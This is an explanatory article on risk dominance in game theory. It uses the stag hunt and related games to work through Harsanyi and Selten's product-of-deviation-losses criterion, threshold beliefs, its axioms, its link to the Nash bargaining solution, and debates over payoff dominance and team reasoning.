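# Risk Dominance: Harsanyi and Selten's Criterion for Choosing Among Nash Equilibria, and Its Use in Cooperation Problems

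## The choice between several Nash equilibria

Risk dominance is a criterion in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. It applies when a game has more than one stable outcome. Each player would lose something by abandoning such an outcome alone, and risk dominance selects the outcome for which the product of these losses is larger. This is often the safe outcome rather than the one everybody would like best. In *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*, Harsanyi and Selten (1988) made risk dominance a central part of a theory of how rational people should play. Game theorists have disagreed ever since about whether rational people should choose this way and whether actual people do.

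### Games and equilibria

In game theory, a game consists of players, a list of strategies for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. A payoff is a number that measures how much the player wants that result, all things considered. In the simplest case, the players choose once, at the same time and without talking, and no outside authority can hold them to an agreement.

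For example, two hunters each choose between hunting a stag, which takes both of them to catch, and hunting a hare, which one can catch alone. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff, and the second is the column player's.

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

The numbers come from Eric van Damme's *Strategic Equilibrium* (2002), which adapts them from an example by Robert Aumann. If both hunters go after the stag, they get 4 each. If only one does, that hunter gets nothing and the other, who hunts hares, gets 3. If both hunt hares, they get 2 each, less than a lone hare hunter, perhaps because they compete for the same hares. So whatever a player does, they are better off if the other plays Stag.

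A player's best reply is the strategy with the highest payoff given what the other player does, or what the player believes the other will do. The best reply to Stag is Stag, which gives 4 rather than 3, and the best reply to Hare is Hare, which gives 2 rather than 0. A Nash equilibrium, which the mathematician John Nash defined around 1950, is a set of strategies, one per player, that are all best replies to each other, so no player can gain by switching alone. Both players hunting the stag is therefore an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hares. If one hunts the stag and the other hunts hares, they are not in equilibrium, because the stag hunter would gain 2 by switching to Hare and the hare hunter would gain 1 by switching to Stag.

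Both of these equilibria are strict, meaning that a player who switches alone gets a lower payoff. Leaving the stag hunt lowers that player's payoff by 1, and leaving the hare hunt lowers it by 2.

The game also has a third equilibrium, in mixed strategies, which assign a probability to each available strategy. If the other hunter plays Stag with probability *p*, the expected payoff is 4*p* from Stag and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, from Hare. The two are equal when *p* is 2/3. If each hunter plays Stag with probability 2/3, neither can gain by changing strategy, and each expects 8/3, or about 2.67. This equilibrium is not strict, because each player does equally well with either strategy and so has no reason to prefer these probabilities to any others. Partly for that reason, many game theorists interpret the 2/3 as one player's belief about what the other will do, rather than as deliberate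 randomising. On that interpretation, a hunter must be more than two-thirds sure that the other will play Stag before Stag becomes the better choice.

One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if it gives every player more. Here the stag hunt payoff-dominates the hare hunt because each hunter gets 4 instead of 2, so both hunters prefer it. The only difficulty is that each has to choose before knowing what the other has chosen.

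### Where the game comes from and what it models

The story comes from Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* (1755), in a conjectural history of how people first came to cooperate. Early humans hunting a deer understood that each of them had to keep his position. But if a hare ran past within reach of one of them, he went after it and did not much care that his companions lost their prey. Rousseau attributed this to a lack of foresight. In the modern game, the hunters know that the stag is worth more, but they may still go for the hare because they are not sure the others will hunt the stag.

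The philosopher Brian Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, finds the same structure in David Hume's examples. Two men in a boat get nowhere unless both row, and the worst outcome for either is to row while the other sits. Two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, since each knows that the project fails if he drops out, but Hume thought it impossible to get a thousand people to do the same. Skyrms also treats the founding of a social contract as a stag hunt. Life without the contract has to be an equilibrium, or people could easily leave it, and life under the contract has to be one too, or the contract would not last.

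*Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (van Damme and Carlsson 1993) collects several of the many other cases that economists and political scientists have found. In team production, a worker's effort is wasted unless enough colleagues also make an effort, so shirking is the safe choice, like hunting hare. A farmer can eat what the farm grows or take it to market to trade for something better, but the trip is only worthwhile if other people have also come to trade. In the security dilemma of international relations, two states would both be better off with few weapons, but a state that disarms alone is vulnerable. Some macroeconomists explain slumps similarly: each firm would expand if it expected the others to, but none expects this, so none expands.

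The prisoner's dilemma is the more famous game about cooperation, and it poses a different problem. Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues (1994), in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*, trace it to the spring of 1950, when Albert Tucker, Nash's thesis adviser, needed an example for a seminar he was giving to psychologists at Stanford. A change to one number turns the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. Let a player who chooses Hare against Stag receive 5 instead of 3:

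| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **Hare** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

Now Hare is the best reply to Stag as well as to Hare. Even a player who was certain that the other would cooperate would do better by defecting. Both playing Hare is therefore the only equilibrium, and a single play poses no selection problem. Repetition can change this, and can turn the prisoner's dilemma into something like a stag hunt. In the stag hunt itself, cooperation requires neither sacrifice nor enforcement. According to Skyrms, individual rationality conflicts with mutual benefit in the prisoner's dilemma, while in the stag hunt a rational player has to weigh mutual benefit against personal risk.

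### Why refining the equilibrium concept does not help

Having two equilibria is a problem for one of the main justifications of Nash equilibrium. In his doctoral thesis, Nash asked what a rational prediction of rational play would look like. He assumed that the prediction would be unique, that players could work it out and use it, and that knowing it would give none of them a reason to act differently. Such a prediction must be a Nash equilibrium, because otherwise a player who knew it would depart from it. But this argument assumes uniqueness. Two hunters who know all this, and know that they are both rational, can conclude that a unique prediction would have to be the stag hunt, the hare hunt or the mixed equilibrium, but they cannot work out which.

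For a while, game theorists tried to narrow the choice by looking for defects in some of the equilibria. Nash's definition allows some odd ones, and from the 1960s onwards game theorists proposed a series of refinements, which are extra conditions an equilibrium must meet to count as reasonable. The best known is trembling-hand perfection, which Selten published in 1975. In this refinement, players intend to follow their strategies but occasionally slip, so every strategy has some small chance of being played. An equilibrium of the original game is perfect if it is the limit of a sequence of equilibria of these games with slips as the chance of slipping shrinks to zero.

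Suppose two players each choose A or B, and both get 1 if both choose A and 0 otherwise. Both choosing B is a Nash equilibrium, since a player who switches alone still gets 0. But if there is any chance that the other player will play A by mistake, A is better than B, so this equilibrium fails the test.

In the stag hunt, the same test eliminates neither strict equilibrium. If both hunters are expected to play Hare, but the other hunter plays Stag by mistake with probability *e*, Hare yields 2 + *e* and Stag yields 4*e*, so Hare is better as long as *e* is below 2/3. If both are expected to play Stag, but the other hunter plays Hare by mistake with probability *e*, Stag yields 4 − 4*e* and Hare yields 3 − *e*, so Stag is better as long as *e* is below 1/3. Both equilibria pass the test because it lets *e* shrink towards zero, well below both thresholds.

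The same reasoning applies to any strict equilibrium, whatever the exact payoffs. Each player would lose a definite amount by switching, and expected payoffs change only gradually as the probabilities change, so a small enough disturbance cannot make up the loss. Strict equilibria also pass later tests that are harder than Selten's, including some that require stability against every small disturbance of a certain kind. According to van Damme's survey of the field, they pass every test proposed up to that time.

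Refinement was arguably the wrong tool for a deeper reason. A vanishing tremble describes a player who is almost certain of what the other will do, but the hunters face strategic uncertainty, which is doubt about what the other player will do even when both know every payoff. Knowing that the other is rational does not remove this doubt, since a rational hunter who expects Stag plays Stag and one who expects Hare plays Hare. One hunter could even play Stag while the other plays Hare, both having reasoned correctly from beliefs that happened not to match.

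Van Damme and Carlsson illustrate this doubt with a bet. You win $10,000 if a stranger, with whom you cannot communicate, accepts a similar bet, and you lose $90,000 if the stranger declines. Both accepting is a strict equilibrium, and it is better for both of you than both declining. But if you care only about your average winnings, accepting makes sense only if the stranger is more than 90% likely to accept too. Van Damme and Carlsson suspect that many people would hesitate even if they could talk to the stranger first.

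So a theorist who wants a single answer needs a different kind of criterion, one that compares equilibria that are each sound. This is called equilibrium selection, as distinct from refinement. Nash had already met the problem in an example of a game with two equilibria in pure strategies. He remarked that tests showed a tendency towards one of them, but gave no details. Van Damme, in his contribution to Kuhn and colleagues' seminar, points out that the favoured equilibrium was the less risky one.

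### Harsanyi and Selten's theory

John Harsanyi (1920–2000) was a Hungarian-born economist at Berkeley who had worked out how to analyse games in which players lack information about one another. Reinhard Selten (1930–2016) was a German economist, for many years at Bonn, who had led the work on refinements. According to the Lindau Nobel Mediatheque, they met at a workshop in Jerusalem in 1965. Their collaboration led to their 1988 book, and in 1994 they shared the Nobel prize in economics with Nash. The book's ambitious aim was to provide a procedure for selecting one equilibrium as the solution of any noncooperative game, using only the game's mathematical structure. The players' history, their culture and the labels on their strategies were to make no difference. Two situations with the same strategies and payoffs had to have the same solution, whether the players were hunters or governments.

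This has a drawback, which is easiest to see in a game where the players prefer different equilibria. Suppose two people want to spend the evening together, and one equilibrium gives the first of them 3 and the second 1, while another gives them 1 and 3. If they go to different places, they get nothing. The game is symmetric between them, so a theory based only on its structure cannot favour either one. It has to prescribe the mixed equilibrium, in which each goes to their own favourite place with probability 3/4. They then miss each other more often than not, and each expects 3/4, which is less than the 1 they would get by always going to the other's favourite place together. Real couples presumably decide using some fact outside the game, such as who chose last week. Harsanyi and Selten deliberately excluded such facts to see how far rationality could get without them.

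The stag hunt has no such asymmetry, but the theory's two main criteria still select different equilibria. Payoff dominance selects the one in which the players hunt stag, while risk dominance selects the one in which they hunt hare.

Defenders of payoff dominance think that rational players should hunt the stag. One argument, which draws on Thomas Schelling's idea of tacit bargaining, is that the hunters know they would persuade each other to hunt the stag if they could speak, so they can reach the same conclusion in silence. In 1988, Harsanyi and Selten themselves gave payoff dominance priority over risk dominance whenever the two conflicted, although they knew that its justification was open to question. Van Damme and Carlsson object that the argument comes close to assuming that the players reason as a group, when the task was to explain what each would do alone.

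Two separate arguments support risk dominance. In the first, careful reasoners who have even slight doubts about the payoffs, and so about each other's reasoning, end up choosing the safer equilibrium. The second doesn't assume careful reasoning. It concerns which equilibrium a large population plays most of the time when its members play the game repeatedly, copy what has worked and sometimes make mistakes.

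Other game theorists doubt that either criterion determines what people do. Van Damme describes an approach, incompatible with Harsanyi and Selten's, in which a game can have several solutions and the context determines which one the players reach. The experiments theorists cite do not obviously favour one side. Skyrms mentions evidence that people will hunt the stag even when doing so is risky, while van Damme and Carlsson mention subjects who frequently fail to coordinate on the equilibrium that is best for everyone.

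## How risk dominance is defined and calculated

### The product of deviation losses

A player's deviation loss at an equilibrium is the payoff that player loses by switching strategies while the other player does not. In a game with two players, two strategies each and two strict equilibria, the equilibrium with the larger product of the two players' deviation losses risk-dominates the other. If the products are equal, neither equilibrium risk-dominates the other.

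A hunter loses 1 by being the only one to switch from stag to hare, and 2 by being the only one to switch from hare to stag. The product of the two hunters' losses is therefore 1 × 1 = 1 for the stag hunt and 2 × 2 = 4 for the hare hunt, so the hare hunt is risk-dominant because its product is larger.

For the general formula, call the equilibria A and B, after the strategy that both players choose in each. Suppose player 1 loses *a*₁ by leaving A and *b*₁ by leaving B, and player 2 loses *a*₂ and *b*₂. Then A risk-dominates B if

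*a*₁ × *a*₂ > *b*₁ × *b*₂.

In a symmetric game, where both players have the same losses, there is no need to multiply. The equilibrium with the larger loss wins.

Each loss is the difference between a player's two possible payoffs when the other player's choice is held fixed. In the stag hunt, the calculation compares 4 with 3, the payoffs when the other hunter plays Stag, and 2 with 0, the payoffs when the other plays Hare. It does not compare 4 with 2, the comparison that makes (Stag, Stag) payoff-dominant.

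Some texts call the same quantities deviation gains, although a player who deviates alone from a strict equilibrium loses. Treating the losses as negative gains does not change the result, because (−1) × (−1) is still 1 and (−2) × (−2) is still 4.

### Threshold beliefs

The formula is easier to understand in terms of players' beliefs. A player's threshold belief for a strategy is the probability they must assign to the other player choosing that strategy before it becomes their own best reply. For Stag, this threshold is 2/3, the probability from the mixed equilibrium.

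In general, suppose that a player loses *a* by leaving A when the other plays A, and *b* by leaving B when the other plays B. If the player thinks that the other will play A with probability *p*, A is the better choice when *p* × *a* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *b*. The threshold belief for A is therefore *b*/(*a* + *b*). A larger *b* raises the threshold because a player who wrongly expects the other to play A loses more.

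Van Damme measures how risky it is to aim for an equilibrium by adding up the two players' thresholds. On this measure, A risk-dominates B if the thresholds for A sum to less than 1. That turns out to be the product rule in another form. Write *t*₁ and *t*₂ for the thresholds. The condition *t*₁ + *t*₂ < 1 is the same as *t*₁ < 1 − *t*₂, or

*b*₁/(*a*₁ + *b*₁) < *a*₂/(*a*₂ + *b*₂).

Multiplying out gives *b*₁*a*₂ + *b*₁*b*₂ < *a*₁*a*₂ + *b*₁*a*₂. Cancelling *b*₁*a*₂ leaves *b*₁*b*₂ < *a*₁*a*₂. In the stag hunt, the thresholds for Stag sum to 4/3, so Stag fails the test. The thresholds for Hare are 1/3 each and sum to 2/3, so Hare passes.

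Game theorists also use thresholds to describe a single equilibrium. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare call an equilibrium (*p*₁, *p*₂)-dominant if player 1's strategy is a best reply whenever player 1 assigns at least probability *p*₁ to player 2 playing their part, and likewise for player 2 with *p*₂. Both players hunting stag is (2/3, 2/3)-dominant, and both hunting hare is (1/3, 1/3)-dominant.

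A third, geometric version of the criterion compares two areas within a square whose sides have length 1. The horizontal axis is the probability that player 1 plays A, and the vertical axis is the probability that player 2 does. Each point stands for a pair of beliefs, one about each player. A is the best reply for both players in a rectangle at the top right, where both probabilities are above the thresholds, and its area is (1 − *t*₁)(1 − *t*₂). B is the best reply for both in a rectangle at the bottom left, with area *t*₁*t*₂. The first area is larger exactly when *t*₁ + *t*₂ is less than 1, so the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one that more pairs of beliefs support.

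In the stag hunt, the Stag rectangle covers 1/9 of the square and the Hare rectangle covers 4/9. In the remaining 4/9, one hunter is confident enough to play Stag and the other is not, so their best replies differ.

Symmetric games allow a shortcut. If the two thresholds are equal, they sum to less than 1 only if each is below 1/2, so we only need to find the best reply to a 50–50 belief about the other player. Against such a belief, Stag yields an average of 2 and Hare yields 2.5, so Hare is risk-dominant. *Playing It Safe* (Pease and Whitmeyer, 2026) defines risk dominance for symmetric games in this way, and adds that the action played in the risk-dominant equilibrium is the best one for the majority of possible beliefs.

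A risk-dominant strategy need not have the best worst-case payoff. Van Damme and Carlsson study a stag hunt in which the safe strategy always pays *x*, between 0 and 1, while the risky one pays 1 if the other player also chooses it and 0 otherwise. A player who deviates alone loses 1 − *x* from the risky equilibrium and *x* from the safe one. The safe equilibrium is therefore risk-dominant only if *x* is above 1/2. At *x* = 0.4, the risky equilibrium is risk-dominant, even though the risky strategy can pay 0 and the safe one always pays 0.4.

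### When the players have different losses

The 50–50 shortcut can fail if the players are not in the same position. Consider this game:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 6, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 1, 4 |

Player 1 loses 6 by leaving A and 1 by leaving B. Player 2 loses 1 by leaving A and 4 by leaving B. The products are 6 × 1 = 6 for A and 1 × 4 = 4 for B, so A is risk-dominant. But if each player thinks the other is equally likely to choose A or B, player 1's best reply is A, while player 2's is B, which yields player 2 an average of 2, against 0.5 from A. They would then choose different strategies and get nothing.

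A still risk-dominates B because the two players' thresholds for choosing A sum to 33/35, just below 1. Player 1 needs only a 1/7 chance that player 2 will play A, while player 2 needs a 4/5 chance that player 1 will. Player 1's threshold is further below 1/2 than player 2's is above it. In the square of beliefs, A has an area of 6/35 and B has 4/35. Most of the rest, 24/35, consists of beliefs that lead each player to choose the equilibrium they prefer.

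Kamijo (2023), in *A note on the risk dominance of the Nash demand game*, sets out the reasoning that Harsanyi and Selten had in mind. In this example, it leads both players to A. Player 1 knows that player 2's choice depends on the probability player 2 assigns to player 1 playing A. Player 1 does not know that probability, and so treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Player 2 will play A only if the value is above 4/5, so player 1 expects player 2 to play A with probability 1/5. That exceeds player 1's threshold of 1/7, so player 1 plays A. By the same reasoning, player 2 expects player 1 to play A with probability 6/7 (about 86%). That exceeds player 2's threshold of 4/5 (80%), so player 2 also plays A.

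The players here are maximally unsure about each other's beliefs, rather than about each other's actions. Player 1 expects player 2 to play A with probability 1 − *t*₂ and plays A too if this is above *t*₁, so the thresholds must again sum to less than 1. In the stag hunt, each hunter expects the other to play Stag with probability 1/3, well below the 2/3 they need. For games with more players or more strategies, Harsanyi and Selten start from predictions of this kind and adjust them using the tracing procedure until they reach an equilibrium.

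Van Damme and Carlsson find it somewhat ad hoc to assume a uniform distribution of beliefs. The objection has some merit, because a player might know a good deal about how confident people like the other player usually are, and a uniform distribution would then describe the first player's beliefs poorly. The assumption is better understood as a way to treat both equilibria evenly when the players know only the payoffs.

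A good reason to multiply losses instead of adding them is that each player's payoffs have their own arbitrary scale. Multiplying all of player 2's payoffs by 10 does not change what player 2 wants or would choose. In the game above, the products become 60 for A and 40 for B, so the rule still selects A. But the sums, which were 7 for A and 5 for B, become 16 and 41, so a rule that added losses would switch from A to B because of a change of units.

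### Changing the payoffs without changing the best replies

The difference between risk dominance and payoff dominance is easiest to see by altering the stag hunt a little. Subtract 3 from each hunter's payoff whenever the *other* hunter plays Stag. Perhaps stag hunters trample their neighbour's vegetable garden. The game becomes:

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Hare** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

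The penalty depends only on what the other hunter does, so a hunter cannot avoid it by changing strategy. If the other plays Stag, playing Stag now yields 1 instead of 4, and playing Hare yields 0 instead of 3. If the other plays Hare, the payoffs are still 0 for Stag and 2 for Hare. The deviation losses are therefore still 1 and 2, the threshold belief is still 2/3, and Hare is still risk-dominant.

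But Hare is now also payoff-dominant, since both hunters get 2 from it and only 1 from hunting the stag together. Payoff dominance therefore selects Stag in the original game and Hare in this one, although a hunter with any given belief about what the other will do should make the same choice in both.

Game theorists say that the two games have the same best-reply structure, meaning that for any given belief about the other player, the same strategy is best in both games. Risk dominance depends only on this structure, while payoff dominance also depends on the levels of the payoffs. Much of the disagreement over the two criteria is about whether those levels should matter. A player who chooses alone can affect only payoff differences. But the levels make cooperation worthwhile in the original game, and it seems odd to tell the hunters that a joint gain of 2 each has no bearing on what they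 should expect from each other.

### The four axioms

Harsanyi and Selten did not rest the criterion on a story about beliefs alone. In section 3.9 of their book, they show that any rule for comparing two strict equilibria in a two-by-two game must be the product rule if it meets four conditions. In van Damme's statement of them, they are:

1. **Completeness.** In each game, exactly one of three things is true: A dominates B, B dominates A, or neither dominates.
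2. **Symmetry.** If the players' positions are symmetric, and one of them prefers A while the other prefers B, neither equilibrium dominates.
3. **Best-reply invariance.** If two games have the same best-reply structure, the verdict is the same in both.
4. **Payoff monotonicity.** Suppose A dominates B, or neither dominates. If one player's payoff at A then goes up and all other payoffs stay the same, A dominates B.

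Symmetry applies to cases like the couple who prefer different evenings out. The product rule gives the same result there, since both products are 3 × 1 = 3.

The proof first uses best-reply invariance. Two games in this class have the same best-reply structure exactly when they have the same pair of thresholds. Any rule that satisfies the axiom therefore depends only on those two thresholds.

If the thresholds sum to exactly 1, the game has the same best replies as some symmetric game with opposed preferences, like the couple's. The symmetry axiom implies that neither equilibrium dominates in the symmetric game, and invariance extends this result to the original game. Games whose thresholds sum to 1 are thus the boundary between those where one equilibrium dominates and those where the other does.

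Payoff monotonicity determines which equilibrium dominates when the thresholds do not sum to 1. Raising a player's payoff at A increases what that player would lose by leaving A, which lowers the player's threshold for A. Any game whose thresholds sum to less than 1 has the same best replies as a game made by raising a player's payoff at A in a game whose thresholds sum to exactly 1, so A must dominate. When the sum is greater than 1, the same argument with A and B swapped shows that B dominates.

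The asymmetric game from earlier can be built from a symmetric one that pays players 1 and 2, respectively, 4 and 1 at A, 1 and 4 at B, and nothing if they choose differently. By symmetry, neither equilibrium risk-dominates the other in this game. Raising player 1's payoff at A from 4 to 6 produces the earlier game, so by monotonicity A must risk-dominate B there.

Van Damme and Carlsson call this set of axioms convincing, and three of them are hard to object to. Most of the dispute is about best-reply invariance. A rule that selects the equilibrium with the larger sum of the two players' payoffs satisfies completeness, symmetry and payoff monotonicity, and in the stag hunt it selects Stag, by 8 to 4. Only invariance rules it out. Someone who thinks rational hunters should choose Stag can therefore accept the proof but reject invariance. Van Damme notes that Harsanyi and Selten's full theory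 does not satisfy the axiom either, because it also uses payoff dominance.

The axioms cover only games with two players and two strategies each. In *An Axiomatic Theory of a Risk Dominance Measure for Bipolar Games*, Selten later used eleven axioms to characterise a numerical measure of risk dominance for a wider class of games. These games can have more than two players, but each player still has two strategies, and the advantage of one strategy over the other must change linearly with the probabilities in the other players' mixed strategies. Selten intended the measure as part of a selection theory that was not yet complete.

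### The origin in Nash's bargaining solution

Multiplying gains or losses in this way goes back to Nash's 1950 work on bargaining. Nash considered two people who have to agree on how to divide something and who each have a fallback if they fail to agree. He proposed the agreement that maximizes the product of their gains, where each person's gain is the amount by which their payoff exceeds their fallback.

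Suppose two players have 10 units to divide, each unit is worth 1 to either player, and the fallbacks are 2 for player 1 and 0 for player 2. An equal split gives a product of (5 − 2) × 5 = 15. A split of 6 to 4 gives (6 − 2) × 4 = 16, and 7 to 3 gives 15 again. The solution is 6 to 4 because it gives the largest product, and player 1 gets a slightly larger share because of the better fallback.

Harsanyi and Selten connected this to equilibrium selection through the unanimity game, in which both players name a division at the same time. If they name the same one, they get it, and otherwise they get their fallbacks. Any division that gives both players more than their fallbacks is a strict equilibrium, so the game has many. A player who deviates alone from one of these equilibria gets the fallback, so the deviation loss is the player's gain over the fallback, the same amount that appears in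 Nash's product. The 6 to 4 division therefore risk-dominates an equal split, with a product of 16 against 15. Harsanyi and Selten showed that the division with the largest Nash product risk-dominates every other.

The altered stag hunt, with the trampled gardens, is a unanimity game with two options and fallbacks of 0. We can turn any two-by-two game with two strict equilibria into one by subtracting from each player's payoffs whatever that player would get by failing to match the other's choice. The best replies stay the same, mismatches now pay 0, and the payoffs at each equilibrium are the deviation losses. For someone who accepts best-reply invariance, choosing between Stag and Hare is the same problem as agreeing on a division, and Nash's product applies to both.

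The connection is less obvious in the demand game, a more realistic bargaining game that Nash introduced in 1953. Each player demands an amount, and both get what they demanded as long as the total is no more than 10. A player who asks for too little still gets that amount, so a player loses much less from some deviations than in the unanimity game. At the 6 to 4 division, player 1 loses only 1 by demanding 5, while player 2 loses 4 by demanding 5 because the total is then too high. At the equal split, player 1 loses 3 by demanding 6, and player 2 loses 1 by demanding 4. The products of these losses are 4 and 3, instead of 16 and 15 in the unanimity game, so 6 to 4 still risk-dominates the equal split, and the difference is still 1. Kamijo proves that, for a wide class of utility functions, the difference between the products is the same in both games, so the Nash bargaining solution is also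 the risk-dominant equilibrium of the demand game.

Risk dominance compares two equilibria at a time, and Kamijo points out that with three or more, the comparisons can form a cycle in which one equilibrium dominates a second, the second dominates a third, and the third dominates the first. This can happen because a deviation loss depends on which strategy a player switches to, so an equilibrium's losses can change with the equilibrium it is compared with. Cycles cannot occur in the unanimity bargaining game, because every switch leads to the same fallback. Each division therefore has a single product of deviation losses, and risk dominance ranks the divisions by that product.

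### Doubt about others and aversion to risk

The risk in risk dominance is that the other player might do something else. The criterion does not assume that players dislike risk, because payoffs in game theory already include a player's attitude to gambling. If someone prefers $40 for certain to an even chance of $100 or nothing, and their payoff from nothing is 0, then their payoff from $40 is more than half their payoff from $100. The player then maximises the average payoff. The hunter with a 50–50 belief chooses Hare because its average payoff is 2.5 and Stag's is 2, not because of any extra caution.

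Attitudes to risk do matter when the numbers in the table are sums of money. The payoffs are then some function of the money, and if the function is curved, the deviation losses change. Pease and Whitmeyer give this example, with amounts in money:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 16, 16 | 0, 7 |
| **B** | 7, 0 | 8, 8 |

If players care only about the average amount of money, a 50–50 belief makes A worth 8 and B worth 7.5, so A is risk-dominant. If a player's utility is instead the square root of the money, each extra dollar matters less than the one before. Winning 16 then gives a utility of 4, so A has an average utility of 2. B's is about 2.74, so B is risk-dominant. The threshold belief for A rises from 47% to 68%.

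Pease and Whitmeyer also work out when such a reversal is impossible. They call one action safer than another if, whatever the player's utility function, becoming more risk-averse can only add to the beliefs under which the player prefers that action. When the other player has two possible actions and neither of the player's own actions is always better, one action is safer exactly when its payoffs lie within the range of the other's. If the safer action is risk-dominant to begin with, it stays risk-dominant as risk aversion increases. In the game above, B is safer because its payoffs, 7 and 8, lie between A's payoffs, 0 and 16, but A is risk-dominant to begin with, so a reversal is possible.

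If the payoffs in the stag hunt are amounts of money, Hare pays 2 or 3 and Stag pays 0 or 4, so Hare is safer. Hare is also risk-dominant, because Stag has the higher expected payoff only if the other player chooses Stag with a probability above 67%. With square-root utility, this threshold rises to 84%.

A taste for risk has the opposite effect. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang, 2026) describes attitudes to risk with a single number, β, which is 0 for players who care only about their average payoff, positive for those who like risk and negative for those who dislike it. When β is not 0, the threshold is given by the usual formula with every payoff *x* replaced by *e*^(β*x*). In the stag hunt, the threshold is about 96% if β is −1 and about 16% if β is 1. It falls to 50% when β is roughly 0.28, so players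 with a higher β would choose Stag if they thought the other player had a 50% chance of doing so.

In some games, the value of β does not affect which equilibrium passes the 50–50 test. Mohammadi and colleagues show this for games in which one equilibrium has at least as high a payoff as the other and its strategy has at least as good a worst case, with at least one of these advantages being strict. In one of their examples, the first strategy yields 4 if the other player matches it and 1 if not, while the second yields 2 and 0. The threshold for the first strategy stays below 50% whatever the players' attitude to risk.

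The stag hunt with trampled gardens is another such game. Hare gives a higher payoff when both players choose it, and the worst case is 0 for both strategies, so the threshold for Stag is always above 50%. If β is 1, the threshold is about 79%, compared with 16% in the original game. The two versions are equivalent if the 3 is subtracted from the players' utilities, but not necessarily if it is subtracted from their money. A researcher who pays people to play both versions to test whether payoff levels matter therefore has to know or assume something about the players' attitudes to risk.

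## The case for payoff dominance and the dispute over communication

### Harsanyi and Selten's ranking

Harsanyi and Selten's 1988 procedure applies payoff dominance first, so risk dominance matters only when neither equilibrium is better for everyone, as in the asymmetric game where A gives the players 6 and 1 and B gives them 1 and 4. In the stag hunt, the procedure would select Stag even if hunting the stag alone gave a hunter a payoff of −1,000 instead of 0.

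According to van Damme, this ranking assumes collective rationality, meaning that rational players can rely on each other to do what is best for all of them. Risk dominance uses only individual rationality, since each player weighs their own possible losses against their own doubts. The argument for putting payoff dominance first is that risk dominance is a way of coping with doubt about the other players, and rational players need not have this doubt about each other. If being rational includes playing a payoff-dominant equilibrium when there is one, and both hunters know that the other is rational in this sense, each expects the other to play Stag. Stag is then the best reply, so neither hunter has to gamble or make a sacrifice to play it.

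The same reasoning, however, also supports the opposite principle. If rational people always chose the risk-dominant equilibrium and knew this about each other, each hunter would expect Hare, and Hare would be the best reply. Either principle works once everyone accepts it, but everyone is better off if that principle is payoff dominance, so anyone choosing one principle for all rational players would choose payoff dominance. But a hunter cannot choose the other hunter's principle. Van Damme, who does not find Harsanyi and Selten's arguments fully convincing, points out that the hunters would obviously like to trust each other. It remains to explain when such trust exists and how to create it when it does not.

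### Agreeing in silence

One possible source of trust is what the players can work out about each other without speaking. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that people are surprisingly good at this. *Cooperation, psychological game theory, and limitations of rationality in social interaction* (Colman, 2003) describes one of Schelling's informal experiments, in which two people each choose heads or tails and win if they match. The payoffs favour neither side, but 86% of participants chose heads, as did 87% in a later English study. At these rates, two people match about three times in four. Schelling called a solution that stands out in this way a focal point.

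An equilibrium that is better for everyone also stands out, even to players who share no language or culture. This supports the argument from tacit bargaining. Neither hunter would have any reason to propose hunting hares if they talked, so both can easily predict what they would agree on.

In some games, players do worse if they can't talk. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, imagine two colleagues who want to eat together in a town with three equally good restaurants and a worse one at the railway station. They get 3 each if they meet at a good restaurant and 1 each if they meet at the station. If they can talk, one of them names a good restaurant and both go there. If they can't, they know they would have agreed on a good restaurant but not which one, and they may both end up at the station because it is the only place that stands out. Choosing a good restaurant at random would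 be no better on average, since they would meet only a third of the time. The stag hunt does not have this problem, because only one agreement is best for both hunters.

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert raised a more basic objection to focal points in 1989, and Colman extends it to payoff dominance. He uses a game even easier than the stag hunt, in which two players each choose High or Low. They get 6 each if both choose High, 3 each if both choose Low, and nothing if they choose differently. High is both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant, and few people would hesitate to choose it.

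Colman argues that the usual assumptions of game theory nevertheless do not imply this choice. Those assumptions are that the players are rational, that they know the game, and that all of this is common knowledge. Each player has a reason to choose High only if the other can be expected to choose it. Both would prefer to end up at High, but this alone does not make High the better choice for a player who expects the other to choose Low. The reasoning is circular and gives neither player an independent reason to choose High.

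Colman shows that the players cannot break the circle by reasoning that High has a better best case than Low, 6 instead of 3, and an equally bad worst case. Suppose that the second player would get 7 instead of 0 by choosing Low against High. Low is now better for the second player whatever the first does, so the first player should expect Low and choose it too. But the first player's own payoffs are the same as before, so a first player who compared only best and worst cases would still choose High.

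Another solution is to treat the other player's two choices as equally likely, which makes High worth 3 on average and Low worth 1.5. Colman replies that if this were sound reasoning, the second player could reproduce it and conclude that the first will certainly choose High. The second would then certainly choose High as well, which contradicts the 50–50 belief. This objection is also a problem for risk dominance, since its defenders begin with similar uncertain beliefs. Harsanyi and Selten avoid the contradiction because their tracing procedure treats such beliefs only as a first guess. Colman concludes that the theory is at fault, because people coordinate in such situations quite often.

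### Team reasoning

The economists Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach, and later Natalie Gold, traced the difficulty to the question that each player is supposed to ask. In standard game theory, players ask, "What should I do, given what the other is likely to do?" In team reasoning, they ask, "What should we do?" In the form that Gold and Sugden gave it, the reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. We are the members of a group.
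2. Each of us identifies with the group, and we all know this.
3. Each of us wants the group to do as well as possible.
4. One combination of actions is best for the group.
5. Each of us should therefore do our part in that combination.

This avoids Colman's circle because a team reasoner compares combinations of actions without first predicting what the other player will do. In the stag hunt, the two hunters' payoffs add up to 8 if both play Stag, 4 if both play Hare and 3 if they choose differently. The group does best when both play Stag, so each plays Stag.

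Team reasoning is different from altruism. In the game with High and Low, the players always receive the same payoff. A player who cared about the other as much as about themselves would count every payoff twice, and would still have no reason to choose High unless they expected the other player to choose it.

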